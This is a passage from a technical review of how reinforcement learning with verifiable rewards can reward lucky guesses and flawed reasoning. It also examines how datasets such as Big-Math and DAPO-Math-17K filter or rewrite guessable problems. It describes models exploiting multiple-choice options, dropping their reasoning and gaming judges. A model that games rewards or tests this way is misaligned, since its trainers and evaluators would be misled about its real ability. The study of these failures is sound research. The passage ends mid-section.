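Mang and colleagues found that the trained model answered about 58% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts, but did so with valid reasoning on only 26.7%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed evenly among them would match 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. The gap therefore mostly reflects how easily guesses succeed when a model gets that many attempts, and is weak evidence about the share of ordinary rollouts that are correct by luck.

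In a second experiment on where the lucky answers come from, the model had to answer without any reasoning. Its 64 most probable answers included the correct one for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other flaws.

Mang and colleagues doubt that guessing explains this, because there are so many possible answers, and they suspect the model memorized many of them in pretraining. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational. The wide range of answers rules out blind guessing, but the model could still make informed guesses. In one of the AIME problems, the task is to count the integers up to 2,024 that have a certain property, and the answer is 809. The model's candidates included 1,012, 675, 1,350, 506 and 1,518, all close to simple fractions of 2,024, and 809 is close to two fifths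 of it. A model that systematically favors such fractions could reach 809 without remembering the problem.

GPT-5 and o4-mini also reached some correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues tested both on 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly only through flawed reasoning. GPT-5 gave a flawed argument for 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini for 12 of its 25. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems.

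Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring result by checking reasoning by hand in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They argue that RLVR mainly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, so they had to show that the untrained model's correct answers were not just luck. They filtered out the AIME 2024 problems that looked guessable, then read every chain of thought that led to a correct answer on the hardest of the 18 that remained.

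The untrained model had solved seven of these at least once. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid chain. The model trained with RLVR had solved six, four of them with at least one valid chain. A problem passes if even one of its correct rollouts has a valid chain. At an accuracy just under 5%, a problem would have about 50 correct answers in 1,024 attempts, so most of the correct answers could still be lucky.

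Careful readers can disagree about whether a chain of reasoning is valid, depending on whether they require correct arithmetic as well as a correct equation. Yue and colleagues present a chain about residents who own various objects as an example of correct reasoning. The model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts one total from the other, and it reaches the correct answer, 73.

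### Observations during training

Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR encourages shortcuts because guessing and checking earns more reward than giving up. They did not test this with a training experiment, and their comparison of successive releases cannot isolate the effect of RLVR because each release changes many things at once. In Claude Opus, for example, the rate fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between versions 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8.

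Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*. They took rollouts from two 30-billion-parameter models on the training problems from *DAPO*, cut each chain of thought after 90% of its length, and had the model finish it several times. For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, only 74% of the new endings reached the same answer, whereas nearly all should have if the reasoning had already settled it. Longer rollouts were more consistent.

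This method needs no judge, and the checker was nearly perfect on these problems, but the method does not measure validity directly. A sound solution can fail on the second attempt if its last tenth contains a difficult calculation, and a solution based on a false rule would pass if the rule always gives the same answer. The 74% is therefore evidence of unsettled answers and late guesses, but provides little evidence about systematic errors.

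Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used the language model Qwen3-32B to look for flawed reasoning on the same dataset. Among rollouts from three models that reached the correct answer, 20% to 40% contained a flaw before any further training. When the team trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, this share stayed at about 30% throughout while accuracy rose, so more flawed solutions earned reward. For example, if the share is 30% and accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, rewarded solutions with flaws rise from 6% to 18% of all rollouts.

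The flat line is puzzling at first, because Ding and colleagues also found that flaws were rarer on problems that a model solved more often. Reasoning may have improved on familiar problems while the model started to match the reference answers on harder ones, where flaws are common. Their definition may also inflate the measured rate of flaws because, taken literally, it counts a rollout as flawed if any step is invalid, even if the model later corrects the mistake.

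They also tested whether rewarding these rollouts does harm. When they treated flawed solutions as failures, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. This suggests that rewarding flawed solutions helps a weak model early in training but holds it back later, at least when the judge can recognize them.

Wen and colleagues saw more improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 *DAPO* questions and had an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the chains of thought. For each question, they calculated the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning, then averaged these shares over the questions. They tracked easy and hard questions separately, counting a question as hard if the untrained model had failed it in all 64 attempts.

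The average share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onward, on both easy and hard questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy grew faster than the share of correct answers with valid reasoning. Flawed solutions can then receive more total reward even as their share of correct answers falls. For example, if accuracy rises from 10% to 40% and the valid share from 50% to 70%, flawed solutions with correct answers rise from 5% of rollouts to 12%.

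It is unclear why one study found that the share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose while the other found that it stayed flat, since they used different models, judges and definitions. Wen and colleagues gave each question equal weight, which would also matter if flaws were concentrated in certain problems. Both studies used a language model as the judge, and neither can rule out that training changed how convincing the solutions looked to the judge.

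### Does the theory cover guessable problems?

Wen and colleagues also have a theoretical reason to expect improvement. Their theorem establishes the pressure against invalid reasoning described earlier, assuming that valid reasoning is more likely than invalid reasoning to end in the reference answer, and that the group of rollouts is large and includes both answers that match the reference and answers that don't.

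Guessable problems with correct labels usually satisfy the first assumption. An answer that matches the label never gets a smaller advantage than one that doesn't, so the sign of the result also holds for small groups, although individual updates are noisier.

The theorem's weakness is that it treats all invalid reasoning as one category. Suppose that 10% of rollouts are valid, 30% use a false rule that matches the reference answer 80% of the time, and the other 60% never match. The average advantage of the invalid rollouts is negative, as the theorem predicts, at about −0.15, but the average for those that use the false rule is +0.97. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce a bias from pretraining if it happens to give the right answers.

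Two experiments by Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, show how much the outcome can vary between problems. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated puzzles, each with a single best solution, and rewarded it only for stating the size of that solution. One puzzle asks for the largest set of activities that do not overlap in time, and the other asks for the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest series of rising values picked in order from a list. The lists had 5 to 16 entries, so the answers were small integers and easy to guess. But the model also had to name the entries it had picked, so the researchers could check the solution itself without a judge.

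On scheduling problems, training improved both the answers and the solutions. The most common answer among 256 samples was correct for 68% of the test problems, up from 24%, and the most common selection of activities was correct for 34%, up from 0.4%. But the written reasoning is still doubtful, because the standard method begins by sorting the activities by finishing time, and the trained model listed them in exactly the right order only 0.4% of the time.

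On the subsequence problems, the model's answers became more reliable, but within a few updates it stopped writing a chain of thought and just stated a number. It also became worse than the untrained model at naming the correct entries. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the exact subsequence instead, the model's most common selection was correct for 42% of the test problems, so it could have learned more than it did.

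They also found that simple features of the list predicted the trained model's answers well (R² = 0.74) but didn't predict the untrained model's answers at all. They interpret this as a sign of superficial heuristics. This is weaker evidence than the collapse, because some of the features come from patience sorting, an algorithm that computes the correct length, and so would also predict the answers of a model that solved the problem properly.

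The subsequence result does not contradict the theorem, which compares finished chains of thought. A policy chooses whether to attempt a derivation before the outcome is known. If attempted derivations reach the right length 30% of the time and quick estimates reach it 50% of the time, training will favor estimating. Valid reasoning can then become rarer even though every successful derivation earns a reward. Alam and Rastogi did not measure these two rates, so this is only a possible explanation for their result.

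Based on the training studies, lucky answers probably receive a substantial part of the reward on *DAPO* problems, but their results conflict on whether training makes such answers rarer. The clearest case of a model abandoning its reasoning comes from one synthetic puzzle. None of these studies trained the same policy on guessable and hard-to-guess versions of the same problems and then compared the reasoning. That comparison would show how much of the damage to reasoning comes from the problems themselves.

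## Does removing the options make a multiple-choice problem safe?

Multiple-choice questions nearly allow that comparison, because a developer can pose the same problem with or without its options. They are also so common that developers are reluctant to discard them, and several recipes rewrite them as open questions. Whether the rewritten questions are safe to train on depends on what the options revealed about the answer and how much of that information remains.

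### What the options give a solver

A blind guess is right 25% of the time on the question "For which positive integer n is n² + n = 182? (A) 11 (B) 12 (C) 13 (D) 14". A solver who notices that n(n + 1) ends in 2 only if n ends in 1, 3, 6 or 8 can eliminate 12 and 14, then guess between the other two and be right half the time. A solver can also try each option in the equation until 13 fits.

A policy that works backwards from the options can prove its answer without relying on luck, for example by checking that 13 × 14 = 182. But this trains the policy to check four candidates instead of finding one, which helps little on problems that don't list any.

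Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much models gain from options by asking 27 models the same questions both ways, using 15 benchmarks that included MATH and the grade-school set GSM8K. Their measure of exploitation can be rearranged as

$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right)$$

where $A_{\text{options}}$ is the accuracy with *k* options and $A_{\text{free}}$ is the accuracy without them. The bracket is the score of a model that answers what it can and guesses blindly at the rest. A model that solves 60% of the questions without options should get 70% with four options, so if it gets 90%, the options have given it another 20 points in some other way.

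Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gap was larger still for reasoning models, although it must be smaller for o3, which already scored 77% without options. Blind guessing explains only part of the gap, because nearly every model scored higher than guessing would explain. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result also explains only part of it, because reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they answered correctly only with options.

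Some of the gap could come from grading, since a correct free answer can be marked wrong because of its format. Raman and colleagues therefore also had models reason before seeing the options and then choose one, and counted a question as solved if either the free answer or the choice was right. All but one of the models they compared this way still did better when they saw the options before reasoning, even after a correction for what the options reveal on their own.

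Models can often choose the correct answer from the options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) showed four models the options but not the question, and in 11 of 12 tests they beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tried this with 12 newer models. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 56% on grade-school science questions. The models often tried to infer the missing question. When they did, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases where they chose the correct answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one.

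In mathematics, the options alone probably reveal less about the answer. Raman and colleagues found that models given only the options did best on benchmarks that people had written as multiple choice, whereas GSM8K and MATH began as free-response sets. Models probably gain more in mathematics from using the options together with the question, as in the n² + n example.

### Finding the questions in Big-Math

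Albalak and colleagues removed multiple-choice, true/false and yes/no questions from *Big-Math* because a model has a 25% to 50% chance of guessing the right answer. They started with 643,374 problems from existing collections, and 463,426 remained after they cleaned each source. They then ran two filters for each format.

The pattern filter deletes strings such as "rectangle ABCD" that would cause false matches, then searches for options labeled A to D or 1 to 4 in order. To find true/false and yes/no questions, it searches the answer and parts of the solution for those words. It also flags questions whose last line contains typical yes/no wording, such as "does" or "can".

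The model filter is a prompt for Llama-3.1-70B. The team ran it, inspected 100 problems it had flagged and 100 it had passed, and added the difficult mistakes to the prompt as examples. They repeated this for five to eight rounds, until they judged that the filter's recall, the share of target questions it found, was above 98%.

| Format | Pattern filter | Model filter | Flagged by both | Flagged by either |
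|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 114,036 | 109,281 | 106,299 | 117,018 |
| True/false | 830 | 122 | 3 | 949 |
| Yes/no | 5,357 | 172 | 154 | 5,375 |

The fourth column is calculated from the others. The two filters mostly agree on multiple choice, where 96,804 of the matches come from Chinese school exams. On true/false questions, they agree on only three of 949 problems. Among olympiad problems, the pattern filter flagged 4,615 yes/no questions and the model filter flagged none. Either most of those matches were false alarms, or the model filter's recall there was far below 98%. The team removed everything that either filter flagged, so the only harm from false alarms was the loss of usable problems.

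Samples of 100 are also too small to confirm a recall of 98%. Even if a sample of 100 unflagged problems contains no multiple-choice problems, up to about 3% of all unflagged problems could still be multiple choice, at 95% confidence. The multiple-choice filters left about 346,000 problems unflagged, so they could have missed up to about 10,000 multiple-choice problems.

### The four-step rewrite

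The filters remove the largest share of problems from some of the best sources. In the subset from the American competitions AMC and AIME, 72.7% of the problems were multiple choice. To recover such problems, Albalak and colleagues used a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, to rewrite them in four steps.

The model first extracts the mathematical concept and the key details, then plans how to remove the options and what form the answer should take. After writing the open version, it checks whether the new question is still effectively multiple choice, whether any information has changed, whether the answer format is clear and whether the question makes sense without the options. A final step verifies that all the expected parts, such as the answer format, are present.

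One successful rewrite in the paper's appendix removes the options 67, 75, 77, 201 and 210 from "What is the sum of the prime factors of 2010?" and asks for the sum "as a single integer". Since 2010 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 67, the answer is 77. A blind guess at the original is right 20% of the time, and a solver who finds only the factor 67 can rule out the option 67. Without the options, a solver needs to find the other factors too.

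The judging step rejected one rewritten question because it still contained options. The original question defines y₁ and y₂ as weighted averages of two different positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, with weights that depend on a number a between 0 and 1. It asks how x₁x₂ compares with y₁y₂ and offers "greater", "equal", "less" and "cannot be determined". The rewritten question asks for ">, < or =".

This rewrite made the question easier to guess because it dropped one of the four choices, "cannot be determined". A solver can now assume that one relation always holds, so a single numerical case is enough to find the answer. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a = ½, the averages are 5/3 and 7/3, and their product is about 3.9. That is more than 3, so the solver can answer "<" without proving anything about other values.

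After judging and verification, 88,983 rewritten questions remained. The team then dropped the questions that Llama-3.1-8B solved in all eight of its attempts, and those that neither it nor Llama-3.1-405B, which had three attempts, ever solved. This left 48,698 questions, and the format and duplicate filters reduced the set to 47,010, about 40% of the multiple-choice questions the team had found.

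The solving test is mainly for catching wrong labels, but it also favors guessable questions. Suppose neither model can solve a question that has only three possible answers. Blind guessing would match the label at least once in 11 attempts about 99% of the time, so the question would almost always stay in the dataset. An equally hard question with a thousand possible answers would stay about 1% of the time.

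### What can survive the rewrite

The judging step is the main defense against bad rewrites, but several of the examples that its prompt tells the judge to follow have the faults the judge should catch.

The judge looks for hidden multiple choice, which includes any wording that limits the answer to a fixed set. In one of the prompt's examples, the points ((t + 1)/t, (t − 1)/t) lie on a curve, and the solver must choose between line, circle, parabola, ellipse and hyperbola. The prompt labels a rewrite that lists these names in brackets as bad and one that asks for "the type of coordinate geometry curve" as good. But a solver who knows school geometry will think of the same five curves. The correct answer is a line, because the two coordinates always add up to 2, and a policy can give that answer without using this fact. The example therefore teaches the judge to detect a printed list of options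 but not a small range of possible answers.

Some questions need their options to have a single answer. Another item in the prompt describes strips of wood 0.7 and 0.8 meters long and asks which of the listed lengths can't be made by joining them. Without the list, 1 meter, 2 meters and 2.7 meters are all correct. The judge checks for this problem by assessing whether a question can stand alone. One good example given to the judge defines an operation on pairs of numbers and asks which pair (x, y) leaves (a, b) unchanged. The approved rewrite adds "for all real numbers a and b", because some values of a and b would otherwise allow many answers.

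Removing the options can also change the answer. In one original problem, the solver must choose which of −3, −2, 2, 3 and 6 is a root of x² − x − 6 = 0. The problem was already faulty, because both −2 and 3 are roots. The approved rewrite requires all the roots in increasing order. If the dataset still stores 3, a policy that correctly answers "−2, 3" gets no reward. This example violates the rewriting model's instructions, which require the final answer to stay the same.

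Removing the options can leave the form of the answer unclear, because options also show the solver which units, rounding and notation to use. The judge checks that the new question specifies these, but a specification can be wrong. In an example from the rewriting prompt, the original question is which of several volumes is closest to a cube's volume minus 3 units. The rewritten question requires the volume in cubic meters to five decimal places, but the only length in the problem is "10 units", so the answer depends on how long a unit is.

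A more tolerant checker could accept different forms of an answer, but it could not fix the cube question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends testing models this way, by removing the options and having a language model decide whether a free answer matches the reference. In training, however, this would reward the policy for exploiting the language model's mistakes, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* observed.

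The judge should reject a rewrite if the rewriting model has added hints or changed the difficulty, but one approved example gives the answer away. In it, a triangle lies in a semicircle of radius r, and s is the sum of the two sides that meet on the arc. The solver must find the maximum of s² and then prove that s² ≤ 8r². The maximum is 8r², so a policy can copy the answer from the problem.

The judge's instructions therefore cover all four faults, but the judge reads a question's text and does not test how often a solver can guess the answer. The judge is also the same model that wrote the question, so it may repeat its own misunderstandings. The verification step checks for missing pieces and would not catch a well-formatted error.

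Albalak and colleagues measured how often Llama-3.1-8B answered the rewritten questions correctly, but they did not measure the questions' guess rate or train a model on them. For about 51% of the questions, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in less than 40% of its attempts. Such a low success rate can suggest that a question is difficult, but it does not rule out guessing, because a model that guessed blindly among three possible answers would succeed 33% of the time.

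### Keeping the options and improving the wrong ones

Guo and colleagues argue that developers should keep the options, because rewriting a question without them can change its meaning and discards wrong options that experts designed to catch particular misconceptions. In their model, strong distractors also lower the guess rate.

Guo and colleagues tested the effect of the number of options on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with ten options per question. They made versions of 8,004 training questions with two, four, six, eight and ten options, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version, and tested every trained model on all five formats. Models generally did best when the training and test questions had similar numbers of options. The researchers conclude from this that the number of options matters less than people think.

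After training with two options, Llama scored 80.3% on two-option tests and 52.4% on ten-option tests. After training with ten, it scored 77.0% and 58.6%. Corrected for blind guessing, Llama's scores are 61% and 47% after two-option training, and 54% on both tests after ten-option training. Much of what two-option training added on two-option questions therefore seems to be skill at choosing between two options. It also made both models tested favor the labels A and B on ten-option questions, although the correct answers were spread evenly from A to J.

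Guo and colleagues then kept the format at two options and varied the wrong one, which they chose by how often a model fell for it. These are the scores on the ten-option test:

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Two options, weakest distractor | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random distractor | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, strongest distractor | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |

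The strongest distractor beats a random one by less than a point, so the results mainly show that weak distractors do harm. With the weakest distractors, the models soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout and their responses became shorter, as one would expect if they were learning to skip the reasoning.

The team developed a method called iterative distractor curation to get stronger distractors. A language model proposes new wrong options, and the policy answers the question with these included. Over seven rounds, the method keeps options that the policy sometimes chooses and replaces the weakest with stronger ones. A separate check removes proposals that mean the same as the correct answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". In a sample of 5,000 questions, 4.4% had at least one such proposal.

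They applied this to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and compared it with three ways of removing the options. The scores are averages over five medical tests.

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.4% | 48.6% |
| Original options | 40.9% | 49.5% |
| Options removed from every question | 40.8% | 50.5% |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions dropped | 40.9% | 50.9% |
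| Rewritten by a language model | 40.4% | 50.5% |
| Curated wrong options | 42.6% | 51.9% |

Guo and colleagues report that curation improves scores over the untrained models by 3.23 points for Qwen and 3.27 for Llama. The gains over training on the original options are smaller, at 1.73 points for Qwen and 2.45 for Llama. Over the best open version, they are 1.73 and 0.99 points. The repeated runs don't show how stable these smaller differences are, because their scores for training on the original options almost exactly match the untrained models' scores in the main comparison.

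The choice of tests also favors curated options, because four of the five tests are multiple choice and the team had already found that models do better when training and test formats match. On the fifth, which asks for short answers, Llama did slightly better after training on open questions, but Qwen did better after training with curated options.

Curation reduced lucky answers from 26% to 11% in a sample of 200 pairs of responses. Guo and colleagues did not measure this rate for the open versions, so their experiments can't show which approach leaves less guessing.

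Raman and colleagues are more skeptical about strong distractors. Most models gained less from the options in MMLU-Pro than from those in MMLU, an older benchmark with four options and weaker distractors. But reasoning models still gained more from the options in MMLU-Pro than other models did from those in MMLU. The two studies are compatible, since Guo and colleagues found that distractors worked best when tailored to the policy. But they chose distractors that misled the policy when it answered without a chain of thought, before training began. Those distractors may no longer mislead a policy that reasons or has improved.

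The conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (ICML 2026) also reports that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor indicator of the mistake it made. If so, penalizing the model for choosing that option may not correct the misconception the option was written to catch.

None of Guo and colleagues' experiments focuses on mathematics. They tested general knowledge, medicine and, on a smaller scale, law, where curation added 2.7 points on roughly 100 questions. In mathematics, tempting wrong options offer little protection because a solver can often test each option by calculation. For example, substituting the options into n² + n = 182 shows that only 13 fits. Open questions also suit mathematics better than medicine, because comparing numbers is easier than recognizing that thiamine is vitamin B1. The case for keeping options is therefore weaker in mathematics than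 in the fields Guo and colleagues tested.

### What other recipes do

Developers have not settled on one approach to multiple-choice questions. According to Guo and colleagues, *Kimi k1.5* discards them or converts them to open questions, and ByteDance does the same for its model Seed-Thinking-v1.5. Nvidia's Nemotron-CrossThink recipe drops questions that depend on their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following", and converts the rest.

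Outside mathematics, some recipes add options to questions that had none. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) has the policy pick the better of two responses to an open-ended task, so a blind guess earns the reward half the time. *OmniReasoner* (2026), which trains a model on long videos, converts open questions into four-option ones. Its instructions require options of nearly equal length and forbid making the correct one the longest or the shortest. A second model then tries to answer each question without seeing the video, and the recipe discards those the model can answer with high confidence.

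*Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), whose training data include mathematics, tests directly whether problems in any format can be guessed. It removes a problem if small models get the answer right in any of eight attempts without thinking first. A blind guesser would get a four-option question right at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time, so the test would remove most such questions. By the same calculation, it would remove a rewritten question with only three possible answers about 96% of the time.

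## How far do integer answers and guessing tests protect a dataset?

Removing the answer options helps only with multiple-choice problems. For other problems, developers can restrict the form of the answer or test whether a model can guess it. DAPO-Math-17K, the dataset released with *DAPO*, restricts answers to integers. Several of the studies of flawed reasoning described above used problems from this dataset.

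### The rewrite behind DAPO-Math-17K

*DAPO* collected problems from the web and official competition sites through scraping and manual annotation. The answers included formulas, expressions and numbers, which are hard to parse with fixed rules, so *DAPO* selected and rewrote problems to make every answer an integer, as in the AIME. The stated aim was to reduce parsing errors, and the paper doesn't mention guessing.

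A language model does the rewriting in four steps. It extracts the format of the original answer, rewrites the problem, solves the new version and gives an integer. For instance, an answer of the form (a + √b)/c becomes a + b + c. The team guided each step with worked examples or detailed instructions and found the results satisfactory "in most cases", but reported no error rate.

In the paper's example, x and y are real numbers with x² + y² − 22x − 16y + 113 = 0, and the task is to find the smallest possible x. The stored answer is 11 − 2√6. The rewritten problem adds that the answer has the form k − m√n, where k, m and n are integers, and the task becomes finding k + m + n. Its reference answer is 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

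The original answer, 11 − 2√6, is wrong. Completing the squares gives (x − 11)² + (y − 8)² = 72, a circle of radius 6√2, so the smallest x is 11 − 6√2. But 11 + 2 + 6 and 11 + 6 + 2 are both 19, so the new label happens to be correct. A rollout ending in either answer now earns the reward, whereas with the old label only the wrong one would have.

The rewriting model missed the error because its "solving" step only added the three numbers in the stored answer and didn't use the circle. Most wrong labels would also pass through this step undetected, and few would become correct by coincidence.

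The new wording also omits the requirement, usual in competition problems, that no square of a prime divides n. This makes the problem ambiguous, since √72 equals 6√2, 3√8, 2√18 and 1√72, and so the sums 19, 22, 31 and 84 all fit. The omission probably does little harm here, because nearly every rollout will simplify the root fully.

### Does the conversion make guessing harder?

Replacing an answer of the form (a + √b)/c with the integer a + b + c discards information. For example, (1 + √5)/2 and (3 + √3)/2 both become 8. Of the 21 triples of positive integers that add up to 8, 12 give different irrational numbers in simplest form. Suppose a problem asks for the larger root of x² − x − 1 = 0, which is (1 + √5)/2. A rollout that mistakenly solves 2x² − 6x + 3 = 0 and gets (3 + √3)/2 still earns the reward, because 3 + 3 + 2 is also 8.

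Fractions have the same weakness. In another problem shown in *DAPO*, the volume of a tetrahedron has the form k/m, and the required answer is k + m. The volume is 3/4, so the correct answer is 7. A rollout that inverts a ratio and gets 4/3 also produces 7, as does one that gets 1/6, 2/5, 5/2 or 6/1.

Asking for the sum of several numbers instead of the numbers themselves can make an answer much easier to guess. Suppose a solver knows only that a, b and c are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and that all 125 combinations are equally likely. A guess at the exact combination is right 0.8% of the time, but a guess that the sum is 9 is right 15% of the time, because 19 of the combinations add up to 9.

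Replacing an expression with the sum of its integers can't lower the guess rate if the policy keeps guessing as before. Any rollout that would have guessed the original expression still gets the sum right, as long as it can add, and some rollouts that reach a different expression now match too because theirs has the same sum. For example, (17 + √389)/10 becomes 416, which a blind guess is unlikely to match, but a blind guess was already unlikely to match the original expression.

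The new wording can also help a policy guess. In the circle problem, a policy can get k = 11 by halving the 22, and the stated form shows that the rest is a whole number times a root. If the policy considers only small values of m and n, a dozen or so totals remain. In the tetrahedron problem, the form k/m reveals that the volume is rational, so a volume containing √3 must be wrong. A policy that gets such a volume may then find its mistake, which is useful, or it may drop the root and answer with whatever is left.

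### The integers that needed no conversion

Problems whose answers were integers from the start may be a larger worry. One in the dataset begins with 111 pieces of clay of equal mass. In one turn, a player chooses several groups with the same number of pieces and presses each group into a single piece. The task is to find the fewest turns needed to end up with 11 pieces of different masses, and the answer is 2. One turn is too few because it leaves at most two different masses. A policy can rule out one turn with this short argument and then answer 2 without doing the difficult part, which is finding two turns that work.

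*DAPO* doesn't report how its integer answers are distributed, so it's hard to say how common such answers are. In MATH, about a quarter of the answers are integers from −10 to 10, by Wang and colleagues' count. A similar share of DAPO-Math-17K would be roughly 4,000 problems. The real share could be higher, since every answer is an integer, or lower, since the sums tend to be larger than the numbers added.

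The number of distinct problems is clearer. *DAPO-17.4k*, a repackaged version, has 17,398 rows, while the original release, BytedTsinghua-SIA's *DAPO-Math-17k*, is in the size class of one to ten million rows. That implies at least 57 copies of each problem on average. Wen and colleagues note that the duplication is deliberate, for compatibility with an old version of the training software verl. If every problem has the same number of copies, the only effect is that one pass through the file takes longer. But a researcher who counted rows without removing the copies would greatly overestimate the number of distinct problems.

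Other teams have cleaned the data without auditing it for guessing. In *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Song and Zheng (2025) combined it with about 48,000 problems from two other sets. They extracted answers again from the written solutions, dropped problems where the new and original answers disagreed, and removed empty, incomplete and duplicate entries. About 59,000 of roughly 65,000 problems remained, but they don't report how many were removed from each source or for each reason. A guessable problem with a consistent answer would pass all of these checks.

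*DAPO* reports that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation set, and attributes this to overfitting. This could be a sign that the policy learned to produce the right integers without deriving them, but memorizing sound solutions would have the same effect.

### Asking a model to guess

*Kimi k1.5* describes a filter for questions whose answers a model can guess. After excluding multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, the Kimi Team prompt a model to guess the answer to each remaining question without any chain of thought. They remove the question if the model gets it right within *N* attempts. They report that *N* = 8 removes most of the questions that are easy to hack, but not how many questions it removes or how they determined which ones were easy to hack.

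If each direct guess independently matches with probability *p*, a problem survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Chance that a direct guess matches | Survives 8 attempts | Survives 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | practically 0% |

With eight attempts, the test removes more than half of the problems only when the guess rate *p* is above about 8.3%. It removes most problems that ask for a remainder modulo 3, but two thirds of the problems with a 5% guess rate, such as those with 20 plausible answers, stay in the dataset. If the policy can't solve one of these, it still guesses the correct answer at least once in 56% of its groups of 16 rollouts. Removing 95% of such problems would take 59 attempts at each, or 299 if the guess rate were 1%.

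The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which depends on how the answers are sampled. At a low temperature, a model may give the same answer eight times, so the test checks little more than a single guess. If the prompt instead asks for eight different answers, the test removes every problem with seven possible remainders, whereas eight independent, uniformly random guesses would leave 29% of them in the dataset. The Kimi Team's description is compatible with either method.

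Guessable problems that pass the test can also come up more often in training. The Kimi Team sample problems in proportion to 1 − *s*, where *s* is the policy's success rate on the problem, to focus training on the policy's weaknesses. A problem that the policy can't solve but guesses correctly 5% of the time gets a weight of 0.95, while one that it solves properly half the time gets 0.5. The guessable problem is therefore sampled nearly twice as often, even though the policy could learn more from the other one.

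### Mental arithmetic and half-finished work

A direct answer isn't always a guess. A model may know that 36 has nine divisors, or may work it out without writing anything down. The test counts both as guessing and removes the problem.

Losing very easy problems does little harm, because a policy that always gets them right learns nothing from them. The more harmful losses are among problems of medium difficulty. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 15% of the time without a chain of thought. The test removes that problem with a probability of 73%. If the model's pass rate with a chain of thought is 70%, and invalid rollouts match the reference answer as often as direct guesses do, only about 8% of the reward goes to lucky answers. If the pass rate is 20%, the figure is 71%. Only the problem with the 70% pass rate is worth keeping, but the test is equally likely to remove either.

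Comparing the two rates would do so, and it would take little extra computation because the Kimi Team already have a model answer each problem ten times to estimate its difficulty. Ten answers give only a rough estimate, though, so the comparison would show large differences, such as 70% against 20%, more reliably than small ones.

Raising *N* to catch more guesses also increases the losses. When Mang and colleagues' small model answered problems without reasoning, the correct answer was often among its 64 most probable ones. A test that allowed 64 different guesses would remove every such problem. Some would be no loss, particularly if the model had memorized their answers, but a developer with few hard problems might hesitate to remove them all.

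A guessing test can also make the opposite error and keep problems that a policy can guess after doing some of the work. For example, a problem might ask for the sum of the cubes of the first 40 positive integers, which is 672,400. A model has almost no chance of guessing this outright without the formula, so the problem passes the test. But during a rollout, the model can compute the first four totals, 1, 9, 36 and 100, identify them as the squares of 1, 3, 6 and 10, and extend the pattern to 820² without proving it.

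Formula guessing, the most common shortcut that Ren and colleagues found in mathematics, needs a chain of thought. A test that forbids one measures roughly the blind-chance term in the guess rate, plus correct guesses from false rules that a model can apply without writing out its steps. It misses most other guessing.

The test can also raise the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 problems have labels that no model would ever produce. If the test removes 40% of the correctly labeled problems, 570 of them remain with all 50 wrong ones, and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to about 8%. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* follows its version of the test with a filter that drops problems that strong models never solve. This filter would remove many of the wrongly labeled problems, but it also removes any correctly labeled problem that is too hard for those models.

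### Removing the rare matches instead

Yue and colleagues also have a model answer without a chain of thought, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a match. They sampled several direct answers to each AIME 2024 problem from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. They considered a problem guessable if the correct answer came up with a low but non-zero probability, such as under 5%, and removed 12 of the 30 problems for this reason. They kept problems that the model often answered correctly without a chain of thought, because they thought these were probably easy and could be solved by valid reasoning.

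The table compares the two rules, assuming that Yue and colleagues' rule uses enough samples to detect a rare match.

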